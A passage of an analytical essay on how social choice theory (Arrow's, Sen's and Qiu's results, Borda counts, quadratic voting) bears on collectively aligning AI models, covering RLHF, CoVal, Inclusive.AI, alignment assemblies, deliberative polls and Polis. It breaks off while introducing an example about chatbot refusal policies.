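*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites an apparent counter-result, a proof that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single evaluator judges each comparison. Both results can hold. With one judgment per pair, the "majority" is only one person's choice, and an answer wins either all or none of its comparisons with any given rival. If those judgments are consistent, ranking the answers by their wins reproduces them.

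The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged, so all its scores depend on the same set of parameters. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, with a simple reward model of this kind, training can give the lower score to an answer that everyone prefers. The parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the rest well may mean getting the unanimous one wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that real training may break a condition that the Borda rule always satisfies.

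### When the organiser sees only a sample

OpenAI's participants each ranked answers to a few of about 1,000 prompts, and about 17 people saw each prompt. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, extends Arrow's theorem to situations like this. In Qiu's model, the organiser draws a random sample, and each item in it is one person's ranking of the options on one issue. From this the organiser must produce a collective ranking on every issue, including any that the sample missed. The conditions now describe what happens with near certainty in a large sample:

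- *Unanimity*: if the whole population prefers one option to another, the method does not choose a result that differs from another permitted result only by reversing those two.
- *Independence*: the collective order of two options depends only on how the population orders those two.
- *Convergence*: if the population is not evenly split on two options, the method settles on one order for them.

No method satisfies all three conditions when each issue has three or more options and the method may return any collective ranking. Qiu needs no separate condition against dictators, because the method treats the people in the sample as interchangeable. A larger sample reflects the population's views more accurately, but it does not remove the impossibility.

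Qiu's stronger theorem covers cases where only some results are possible, as when one document has to determine the rankings for every prompt. In the simplest case, the impossibility remains if, on some issue, any permitted result that ranks B above A is still permitted after swapping the two and changing nothing else. The same must hold on that issue for results that rank C above B and for those that rank A above C. It is unclear whether the Model Spec is that flexible, because changing its wording for one prompt often affects others.

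Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no issues, because it requires at least three options. Qiu treats ordinary RLHF labels, where a person picks one of two answers, as yes-or-no issues. But this only partly avoids the problem when several pairs come from the same prompt. As in judgment aggregation, the majority views can be inconsistent with each other. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that ranks the answers consistently has to contradict one of those majorities.

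Qiu also has a more encouraging result. Suppose a rule chooses the permitted outcome that best matches the sample on average. If the sample is large enough, that outcome does nearly as well in the whole population as the best one available. OpenAI's automated route resembles such a rule. The sample needed grows with the number of issues and the flexibility of the possible outcomes. With 17 rankings per prompt, wording that closely fits one prompt may fit those 17 people but few others. Testing each proposal on participants whose rankings weren't used to select it would catch this.

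### What it costs to give up independence

Giving up independence means that the result can depend on which answers people were shown. OpenAI says it generated three of the answers in its study to cover different realistic opinions and added one from GPT-4o, an older model. Hitzig and colleagues describe a slightly different procedure, in which a model wrote answers from various points of view and the team picked four at random. Under either procedure, another selection might have put a different answer first in the merged ranking, even if no participant's opinions had changed.

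Adding a near-copy of one answer can change how the original answers rank. In the five-person example, everyone ranks C directly below B, as they would if C were a clumsier version of B. Nobody prefers C to B, but adding C to the list lifts B above A. If people were instead evenly split between B and its copy, comparisons with B would in effect count twice, which would help other answers that do well against B. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common, because language models tend to phrase a few basic answers in many ways.

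The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. But someone must first decide how to measure similarity, and the remedy's guarantee holds only if small differences between answers have little effect on people's preferences.

People can also exploit the rule. If A's three supporters pretend to like B least by ranking the answers A, C, B, then B's average position drops to 2.2 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that evaluators in RLHF have the same incentive. An ordinary survey participant has little reason to do this, but a campaign group that got its members into the sample might try it.

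Because a chatbot answers the same question many times, it could also vary its reply instead of always giving a single winning answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a training method that aims for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote, on average. In the example of the teacher, the nurse and the driver, the chatbot would decline, summarise and give an opinion a third of the time each. In the five-person example it would always give A, whether or not C was on the list. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the mixture as a whole, though adding a near-copy still can. The drawback is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance.

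Letting C influence the result also has some merit. The two people who rank B first put C between B and A, which may mean that they strongly dislike A. The three who rank A first put B second. The Borda rule chooses B, the only answer that nobody ranked last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability, with the familiar drawback that bland answers do well. But C is a poor measure of how much anyone dislikes A, because the organisers chose to include it in the list.

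Sometimes there is no C. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would slightly prefer to see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college, and their ballots don't show how much they need it.

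## Does measuring strength of feeling avoid Arrow's theorem?

The college company could ask its users to score the Pell Grant information from 0 to 10 instead of only making a choice. Scores of 10 from a few poor students might then outweigh the mild preferences of many rich ones. Scores like these can take a process outside Arrow's theorem only if the organiser either assumes that one student's 10 means as much as another's or gives up independence, as in the Borda count.

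### Why scores alone are not enough

Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem replaces each person's ranking with a set of numbers that show how strongly they prefer one option to another. A person's gap between two options can be twice their gap between two others, but each person has their own scale, so the gaps can't be compared between people. Multiplying all of one person's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the feelings they represent, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how warm a room is. A rule for combining everyone's numbers must therefore produce the same collective ranking before and after such a change. Sen proved that no rule meeting this requirement can also meet Arrow's other conditions when there are three or more options.

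The proof relies on the fact that these scales can be both stretched and shifted, as Baccelli (2022) notes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*. Suppose the teacher scores the summary 8 and an opinion 3. Dividing her scores by five and adding 5.4 turns them into 7 and 6. In the same way, any two scores that put the summary ahead can become any other two that do. Independence prevents the rule from using her third score, which might have revealed her scale. Her two scores therefore show only that she prefers the summary, which is ordinal information, so Arrow's theorem applies again. Sen likewise concluded that cardinality alone does not seem to solve the problem.

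Adding up scores does not respect private scales. The driver could change the winner by scoring up to 100, and the nurse can do it without leaving the 0-to-10 scale:

| | Decline | Summary | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Nurse, using the whole scale | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 5 |
| Nurse, staying near the middle | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| New total with the teacher | 15 | 14 | 5.5 |

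The nurse's second scores are her first scores divided by ten, plus five. Her options stay in the same order, and the gaps between their scores stay in the same proportions, but the winner changes from the summary to declining.

Different rules require different comparisons between people. Adding up scores requires a one-point gap to mean the same for everyone, but it doesn't matter if one person's scores are all a few points higher, because that adds the same amount to every option. Another rule ranks each option by its lowest score, to protect whoever likes it least. This requires comparing levels, such as whether the nurse at 3 is worse off than the teacher at 4. Otherwise, a person who scores everything very low would decide every question alone.

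According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, either kind of comparison allows rules that satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. So does a weaker kind, in which only zero means the same thing for everyone. The organiser can then count how many people fall below zero under each option.

A fixed zero even allows a rule that doesn't compare people's units. If all scores are positive and only the size of each person's unit is arbitrary, the organiser can rank options by the product of people's scores. Doubling one person's scores doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Nash's bargaining solution uses the same fact.

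Theorists disagree about the best way to avoid Arrow's theorem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that using richer information, including comparisons between people, is the most promising approach. Baccelli reports that most social choice theorists now consider dropping the independence condition equally good. The projects that collected strengths of feeling about AI also split between these two approaches, though none of them described its choice that way.

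### CoVal averages people's ratings

The participants who ranked chatbot answers for OpenAI also rated criteria for a good answer, and the CoVal dataset contains those ratings. For each prompt, each participant saw six criteria and could add more. They rated each criterion from −10 to 10, using positive numbers for things the chatbot should do, negative numbers for things it should avoid, and numbers further from zero for criteria they cared about more. After cleaning the data, Hitzig and colleagues had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, roughly 15 per prompt.

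They then scored answers. Each criterion that an answer satisfies contributes

mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4),

and the answer's score is the sum of these contributions, divided by the highest score achievable on that prompt. Given the ratings, the order of two answers does not depend on which other answers are on the list, so the rule escapes the trouble with the Borda count. (The list might still have influenced the ratings, because participants saw four answers before they rated anything.)

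The drawback of this method is that taking the mean treats one person's 8 as equal to another's. Suppose ten cautious people, who never go beyond 3 in either direction, rate a criterion at 3, and four emphatic people rate it at −10. The mean is (30 − 40)/14, or about −0.7, so the criterion counts against an answer. If a cautious 3 expresses as much as an emphatic 10, the mean should have been about +4.3. The researchers could have avoided the problem by counting only whether each rating was positive or negative, which would have given ten in favour and four against. That requires only that zero mean indifference for everyone, but it discards the strength of feeling that the scale was meant to measure.

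A mean can also hide disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, the criterion contributes nothing, as if all 16 had been indifferent.

The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, with diminishing returns. It matters most for criteria that participants wrote themselves, because nobody else saw or rated those. A criterion that one person rated 10 contributes 10 × 1 = 10, and one that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A plain sum would have given the second criterion eight times the weight of the first, and a plain mean would have given it half the weight. Hitzig and colleagues don't derive the fourth root from any principle, and they invite others to try different rules.

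They also published a shorter version with up to four criteria per prompt. They first reworded every criterion so that its weight was positive. For example, participants on balance disliked a criterion about encouraging job advertisements for men only, so the short version has a criterion against encouraging them. They then merged criteria that repeated one another and chose those that had the highest average ratings and were compatible with each other.

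This favours the dominant view at each step, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose nine people rate a criterion at −8 and seven rate it at 8. The average is −1, so the rewording turns the criterion into its opposite, which the seven strongly reject. The reworded criterion's average of 1 is so low that it will probably not make the final four, in which case the subject disappears. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version contains neither criterion. It also gives its remaining criteria equal weight, so strength of feeling helps to determine which criteria are chosen but not how much each one counts towards the score.

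Hitzig and colleagues used both versions in their follow-up study, which covered 140 of the prompts and had 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Both were a little over 60% accurate on individual choices and about 75% accurate on the crowd's order. Wider gaps in score predicted people's choices more reliably. On the original answers, which differed more from one another, accuracy on the crowd's order was only 61% for the full version and 58% for the short one.

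The ratings therefore contain information about which answers people prefer. But the test can't show that an 8 means the same thing for everyone, because the rankings it compared the ratings with don't record how strongly people feel. The short version, which weights all its criteria equally, also did about as well as the full one. This suggests that the exact size of the ratings adds little once the main criteria are known. One could check this by rescaling each participant's ratings to the same spread and seeing whether the predictions improve.

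### Inclusive.AI gave people tokens to spend

Giving everyone the same budget might seem to solve the problem of private scales. Inclusive.AI, one of the ten teams that OpenAI funded, gave its participants voting tokens. The final account is *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026). A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is one whose members vote with tokens recorded on a blockchain. Of the study's 177 participants, 102 took part in a round for people from the global South, in countries such as Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, and 75 in a round for blind people in the United States.

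Participants considered how DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, should respond to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which tends to produce a female nurse and a male CEO. After discussing stereotypes, they divided their tokens among four options: leave the model as it is, use more information about the user, track the user's preferences, or add specific tags to requests.

The team randomly assigned people to one of two voting methods. It called the first "ranked" voting, although participants divided tokens among the options and each token counted as one vote. The second was quadratic voting, in which casting v votes for an option takes v² tokens. One vote takes one token, two take four and three take nine, so each extra vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last. Someone with 100 tokens can cast ten votes for one option or five for each of four.

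The team also gave members equal shares of tokens in half the groups, while in the others a fifth of the people held four-fifths of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters. Quadratic pricing reduces the effect of that inequality. For example, if five people have 16 tokens each and 20 people have one each, and everyone spends all their tokens on a single option, the five cast 80% of the votes under the first method. Under the quadratic one they cast four votes each, or 20 of the 40.

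*Inclusive.AI*, the team's original grant report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, states that different set-ups produced different winners. The average shares of tokens in the 2026 paper differ less between set-ups. In the first round, tracking preferences came top in all four set-ups, with 30% to 34% of tokens. In the second, adding tags came top in three of the four. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 114 Americans, who voted on how a model should interpret a video of a presidential debate. "Provide more specific facts" led in every set-up. These averages weight all participants equally and are calculated before any square roots are taken, so the official counts could still have had other winners.

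### What people judged fair

In the 2026 paper, participants who used quadratic voting rated the process about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale than the other group did, but about 0.2 points lower on both participatory democracy and civil liberties. The distribution of tokens made a bigger difference. When tokens were distributed equally, agreement that the distribution could lead to unexpected outcomes was almost a point lower.

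OpenAI concluded from the project that people see methods as more democratic and fair when they show how strongly people feel and give everyone an equal say. The evidence is better for the equal say than for the strength of feeling. Both methods let participants show strength of feeling by dividing tokens, and no group cast ordinary single votes for comparison. The study can therefore help show how tokens should convert into votes, but not whether people prefer tokens to a plain ballot. The groups were also small, with 18 to 30 people each across the two experiments, and the researchers tested so many measures that chance could produce a few differences of the size they found. In the American experiment, average satisfaction ranged only from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and quadratic voting with equal tokens had the lowest score.

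### What a fixed budget measures

The case for quadratic pricing is that it encourages people to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose the ballot covers several separate issues, each equally likely to be close, and winning on issue j is worth u_j to a voter. The voter wants to make Σ u_j v_j as large as possible, while the cost, Σ v_j², can't exceed the budget B. The best choice is

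v_j = √B × u_j / √(Σ u_k²).

If a voter's stake in one issue is twice their stake in another, they cast twice as many votes on it. If each vote took one token, the voter would do best to spend every token on the issue where their stake is largest.

But the formula also divides by the voter's overall strength of feeling. Suppose the stakes on two issues are 30 and 40 for the teacher, and 3 and 4 for the nurse. With 25 tokens each, both cast three votes on the first issue and four on the second, which uses 9 + 16 = 25 tokens. Their ballots are identical, although the teacher cares ten times as much about both issues. Because the budget is fixed, a ballot shows how strongly a voter feels about one issue relative to another, but not how strongly they feel overall.

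Normalising avoids Sen's theorem by giving up independence. If the organiser adds a third issue, with a stake of 120 for the teacher, she casts about 4.6 votes on it, leaving only 1.2 for the first issue instead of three. The result on the first issue could therefore change even though her opinion of it has not. Baccelli discusses a similar rule, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's scores so that their favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, then adds up everyone's scores. It meets all the conditions of Sen's theorem except independence. Baccelli argues that such rules still compare people, but by where an option falls between each person's own best and worst.

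Whether that is the right thing to compare depends on what well-being is. If well-being is getting what one wants, it makes some sense to treat everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this approach has trouble with expensive tastes and with people who have learned to want little. An equal budget is easier to defend on the principle that everyone should have the same total influence than as a measure of who feels most strongly.

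A token budget would help the poorer students in the Pell Grant example only if the ballot also covered other matters. They could then save their tokens for the grant while richer students spent theirs elsewhere. If the grant were the only question, everyone would spend their whole budget on it, and the ballots would again not measure need.

### Exaggeration, and DeepMind's return to rankings

People can also misreport how strongly they feel. In CoVal, someone who mildly wants a criterion to count does best to rate it 10, because each criterion has its own average and a high rating on one doesn't reduce their influence on the others. If everyone did this, the ratings would amount to a yes-or-no vote. With a budget, people who exaggerate on one point have less left for others, though under the one-token-one-vote method their best strategy is still to put everything on one option.

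Most of Inclusive.AI's participants don't seem to have put all their tokens on one option. In the American group with equal tokens and one vote per token, the share of tokens each participant gave to the most popular option had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. It would have been about 49 if each participant had put all their tokens on one option. But they had little reason to vote strategically, since no developer had promised to adopt the result.

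Researchers at Google DeepMind used scores in an early system for finding agreement, but later moved away from them. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues put people in Britain into groups of four or five and asked them to write their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and participants rated their agreement with each on a seven-point scale. A second model learned to predict these ratings from people's written opinions. The system could then draft 16 statements and show the group the one with the highest welfare, calculated from the predicted ratings.

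The researchers tried several formulas for welfare, ranging from a utilitarian one, which gives everyone's predicted agreement equal weight, to a Rawlsian one, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the person who agrees least. Suppose five people would rate one statement 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all rate another 5. The utilitarian formula picks the first, with an average of 5.8 against 5. The Rawlsian formula picks the second, because its lowest rating is 5 instead of 1. Both formulas assume that a 5 from one participant is equivalent to a 5 from another.

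Even one person's ratings were often inconsistent. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two sets of ratings differed too much, which they took as a sign of inattention. This removed 496 of the 1,524 people in the training data, about a third.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two drawbacks of combining scores this way. It relies on the "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's, and it may reward participants who dramatically overstate their likes and dislikes. In the 2022 system, which made its predictions from written opinions, a participant could have tried this by writing more vehemently.

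Rankings limit exaggeration because a voter can put an option last but not far below last. They do not prevent strategic voting, but neither do scores, because Gibbard's result extends to every kind of ballot. DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, still predicts how much each person will agree with each of several rival statements, but it converts the predictions into rankings and combines those to pick a winner. Arrow's theorem and related results therefore apply again to that step.

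## Do participants in alignment assemblies exchange reasons?

Scores, tokens and rankings record what people want but not why. In a deliberation, the reasons can change the result. In the abortion example, the nurse asked the driver what was wrong with a summary and changed her proposal to meet his objection. A ballot on the original three options would not have allowed that change.

Since 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project has run a series of public exercises that it calls alignment assemblies. An assembly sounds like people talking in a room, but much of the work happened on websites where they voted. To find out whether participants deliberated, one can check the record for four things:

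1. *Reasons*: participants said why they held their views.
2. *Replies*: they heard other people's reasons and could answer them.
3. *Balanced information*: they received the main facts and the arguments on each side.
4. *Revision*: they could change their answers before the organisers fixed the result.

The second condition is the hardest to meet with a large crowd, and it distinguishes a deliberation from a survey with a comment box. The fourth requires only that participants have the opportunity to revise their opinions, so someone who listens to the other side and keeps the same opinion has still deliberated.

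### A thousand voters and six speakers

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five exercises from 2023. Their partners or participants were OpenAI, Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry, the Creative Commons Foundation and policymakers from the White House's Summit for Democracy. The Anthropic exercise produced the public constitution.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the exercise with OpenAI, which took place over two weeks in June 2023. The organisers recruited 1,000 Americans to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used All Our Ideas, the website that some of Anthropic's team preferred to Polis, to choose between pairs of statements about what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They could also add their own statements. The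 final pool had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and the five highest-scoring statements all came from participants.

This part was a vote in which participants compared statements with each other to produce a collective ranking, so Arrow's theorem applies. Most of these concerns are compatible, but only one can be ranked first. The site scored each statement by its ratio of wins to losses. This method is related to the Borda count and, like it, violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The organisers' seed statements made up two-thirds of the pool, and a different set could have changed the relative order of two statements written by participants, even if nobody had changed their mind about those two.

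The voters exchanged few reasons, though some statements contained one. The winning statement included a demand that people fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and gave this reason: "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". But voters may have chosen it for the demand without accepting the reason, and those who rejected it could not tell its author why. Moderators also removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". In a discussion, other participants could have asked the author to explain it. A form on the home page collected free-text comments, so that part was a survey.

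The conversation came afterwards, when six participants met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. The organisers had contacted the first few people who volunteered and spoken to each for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious. One of the six worried that ChatGPT would weaken people's ability to think for themselves, as satellite navigation had weakened their sense of direction, and said she already noticed it in herself. Another found out that chatbots do not generally learn from their conversations with users, so he could not teach one new traits by talking to it.

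The six roundtable participants gave reasons, heard from others, learned something relevant and commented on the report's recommendations. But the roundtable was closer to a focus group on the results than to a deliberation, because the vote was over and nothing the six said could change how the other 994 participants had ranked the statements.

### Global Dialogues

In February 2025 the organisation launched Global Dialogues, a regular series along the same lines. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in six rounds that year. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the project's *Global Dialogues*. The company Prolific supplies demographic data on the participants. They answer questions on Remesh, the platform that Konya and colleagues used for Collective Dialogues. Each round repeats some questions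 to track opinion over time. Other questions present scenarios or come from partners such as AI companies and governments.

The Collective Intelligence Project says that Global Dialogues, unlike ordinary polls, are designed to bring out "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". But when a reader asked about the method behind one set of findings, the organisation replied that it had "surveyed 1000 participants from around 70 countries".

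Much of what participants did is better described as answering a survey. For example, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Participants answered other questions in their own words, and other people then voted on the answers. Agnew, the organisation's research director, quotes several of these answers with the number of people who agreed. One answer about an AI began "She understood exactly what I meant", and 34 participants agreed with it.

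In this format, participants can read each other's reasons, if the answers contain any, but they can respond only by voting, not by asking questions or pointing out mistakes. Konya and colleagues went a little further in Collective Dialogues by showing voters arguments for and against the finished policy.

Global Dialogues also can't yet show whether anyone changed their mind. It repeats questions across rounds, but the organisation didn't plan to start following the same people over time until 2026. Any change in answers between earlier rounds could be due to different people taking part.

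### Small groups in Taiwan

*Alignment Assemblies*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, dates the ministry's partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project to May 2023. The first exercise applied a process developed by the civic group vTaiwan to questions about generative AI, such as copyright and bias. The results were meant to shape an event called the Ideathon. Neither partner's summary explains how participants discussed the questions.

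A second exercise, in March 2024, is much better documented. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, calls it an alignment assembly, but it followed Deliberative Polling, a method that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses around the world. A sample of the public fills in a questionnaire, receives balanced information, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts, and fills in the questionnaire again.

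Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. The organisers assembled 447 participants from the respondents, and they met online for an afternoon in 44 groups of about ten. A handbook gave arguments for and against each proposal on how large platforms should use AI against false information. Software divided speaking time among the members and encouraged quieter ones to talk. Each group chose questions for a panel of eight experts.

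This design meets all four conditions. Participants gave the event 8.12 out of 10 for how equally people took part in their groups, and 7.62 for how much they learned from people with different opinions and experiences. They rated the group discussions 7.01, lower than the handbook and the session with experts, which both scored 8.00. When the ministry asked whether their positions had changed, they gave an average answer of 6.22.

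On most proposals, support fell by a few points but stayed above 75%. Support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell much further, by 27.5 points, from about 83% to 56%. The ministry mentions no control group, so the small changes are hard to interpret, since people may answer slightly differently just because they are answering a second time. That seems unlikely to explain the larger drop. The platform recorded what people said, but the published figures do not show which argument persuaded them.

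The groups also discussed whether to rely on platforms' self-regulation or on government supervision. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for the quality of information, and 86.2% agreed that the government should. At least 71.5% therefore agreed with both statements, although two bodies can hardly both have primary responsibility. These participants had not chosen between the two even after an afternoon of discussion, because the questionnaire did not require a choice.

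Tang says participants at each table of ten had to convince the other nine before an idea could "bubble up". According to the ministry, the groups decided together which questions to ask the experts. The figures on support for each proposal come from questionnaires that participants answered individually. The event was therefore a deliberation followed by a survey, and the groups did not vote on a joint recommendation.

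### How much did discussion change opinions?

Meta used the same method in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States who spent a weekend considering 38 proposals about chatbots. Participants got briefings with pros and cons, talked in small groups by video and questioned experts with competing views. A control group of 1,108 people filled in both questionnaires without attending.

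One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing them. Participants rated it from 0 to 10, and support fell in every country. The middle column of this table comes from subtracting the published difference from the participants' change:

| | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
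| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, the fall among people who had not attended was about half as large as among attendees, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the United States, it was more than a third as large. With only a before-and-after comparison, like the one in Taiwan, the whole fall among attendees would have looked like an effect of the event.

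Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group on 36 questions in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty of the differences were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about seven. The event therefore changed opinions, but unevenly, with 11 significant differences in Spain and only four in the United States. On most questions, average opinion moved little more than it did in the control group. Chang and colleagues point out that these opinions still matter because participants kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. The average can also stay the same when people move in opposite directions.

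The control group is not a perfect match for the participants. The organisers divided people who had expressed interest into the two groups, but only 39% of those they invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire. The people who took part may have differed from those who didn't. The largest effect in Germany was a one-point rise, relative to the control group, in support for using sources from the user's own country. The German participants had started 0.7 points below the control group on that question, so part of the effect may be the initial gap closing on its own.

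The control group missed the whole weekend, including the briefings and the experts as well as the discussion. Some participants also seem to have tried chatbots, since the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The study therefore can't show how much participants were influenced by one another's reasons. To measure that, the organisers would need a third group that received the briefings and watched the experts but did not talk in small groups.

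Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has continued to run such polls. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 on the proposals in Colorado's AI law. It had 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. The next month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in that project.

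According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking the user instead of guessing from location or language. Developers can use conditional answers like these more easily than a plain yes or no, though a carefully worded survey might also have elicited the same answers.

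The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that the organization developed a round of Global Dialogues on AI agents together with this project. If people in the same countries answered the same questions in both exercises, comparing the answers would give a first estimate of what briefings and small groups add to a Remesh session.

### Is Polis a form of deliberation?

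Anthropic's "online deliberation" on Polis had neither small groups nor replies. *Computing consensus* (Connor 2026), an anthropological study of the platform, quotes a 2022 interview in which Colin Megill, one of the makers of Polis, defended leaving replies out. He argued that most people on social media read but do not write, so a small minority produces most of the content. Writing a reply takes effort, he reasoned, but clicking "agree" or "disagree" takes almost none, so a site built around clicking can involve everyone who turns up. In 2016 he had given the more technical reason that leaving out replies turns a conversation into a table of people and statements, which computers can analyse however large it gets.

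Connor objects that this changes the meaning of consensus. In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people create a consensus by talking to one another. Polis instead finds a pattern in votes on isolated statements, which Connor calls an "illusion" of consensus. On this view, people form opinions in relation to others and to real conflicts of interest, so a tool that treats disagreement as noise leaves out much of politics.

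Connor's main example is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His group tried Polis once and gave it up. The software reported points of consensus, but the group saw no connection between the statements. He thinks consensus requires "physical discussion". Connor found no other public criticism of this kind, so it is unclear how common the experience is.

Megill makes a good argument for wide participation, but it does not show that participants exchange reasons. Someone whose statement gets 200 "disagree" votes doesn't learn from them why people disagreed. Participants can put reasons into their statements, but they have only 140 characters. They can answer a statement by submitting another, but the original author may never see the answer. Polis itself therefore meets the first condition at best partly and barely meets the second. Whether it meets the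 third depends on what the organisers give people to read.

The Dutch complaint about unconnected statements applies less to an AI constitution. If 90% of people agree that a chatbot should be honest and 90% agree that it should be accessible to disabled people, both agreements are genuine even though the subjects are unrelated. But the complaint does apply when organisers present the list of statements as something participants worked out together.

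Some supporters reply that Polis is only one part of a process and that discussion happens around it. Connor cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore's view that Polis can supplement discussion but not replace it. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang told OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba that three methods need to run at the same time, including deliberative assemblies of randomly selected people. A large online vote could then show where people differ, and smaller groups could argue about those points.

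This is a sensible way to use Polis, but the defence works only if organisers hold the discussion. Collective Constitutional AI had no discussion stage. The June 2023 exercise, which used a different voting site, included a discussion among six people after the vote had closed. In Taiwan in 2024, hundreds of people talked to each other, but on Stanford's video platform, which was built for discussion. Organisers who want discussion to affect a Polis result could have groups discuss the most divisive statements and then let everyone vote again.

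Interest in fuller discussion has grown. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls indicate only broadly what the public thinks of different proposals for regulating AI. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance, and scheduled workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own informed conversations. People in the same room can easily answer one another, but local organisers would need to give each group equally balanced information. For people in one town to learn from a discussion in another, somebody would also have to pass on the reasons as well as the conclusions.

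## Does deliberation remove the problem Arrow found?

Discussion may make Arrow's theorem irrelevant to a particular vote, though the theorem remains true. The theorem assumes that a voting rule has to work for every possible combination of rankings. If the combinations that cause problems are rare among people who have talked to one another, an ordinary majority vote will usually work.

### Riker's challenge and the deliberative reply

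Riker claimed that Arrow's theorem makes the will of the people an incoherent idea. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) explains that later writers separated this claim into two complaints. The first is that the result of a vote can be unstable, because in a majority cycle some majority always wants to replace the winner. The second is that the result can be ambiguous, because reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. If a policy won only because of the order in which votes were held, a developer can't honestly present it as what the public wants.

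According to Ottonelli and Porello's *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (2012), Riker concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that democracy may offer at most a chance to change who holds power without violence.

Christian List thinks it is too optimistic to expect discussion to bring everyone to the same view, which would leave nothing to aggregate, since very few organisations decide by pure consensus (the Quakers are the usual example). Discussion may still help by changing the pattern of disagreement. Miller argued in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992) that it tends to make preferences single-peaked. John Dryzek and List developed the idea in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) and concluded that deliberation can promote the conditions under which democratic decisions are meaningful.

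They had several kinds of change in mind. People may learn new facts, notice that their views have implications they dislike, or think harder about which reasons they could defend in public. They also meet people who disagree with them. The options can change too, as they did when the nurse proposed a summary that explained its own selection.

### From a cycle to a stable winner

Suppose nine people have to decide how readily a chatbot should refuse requests, such as a request for instructions on picking a lock. They have three policies to choose from:

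- *Strict*: refuse anything that could help someone do harm.
- *Intent*: refuse only if the user seems to mean harm.
- *Lenient*: refuse only if the law requires it.

They begin with these rankings:

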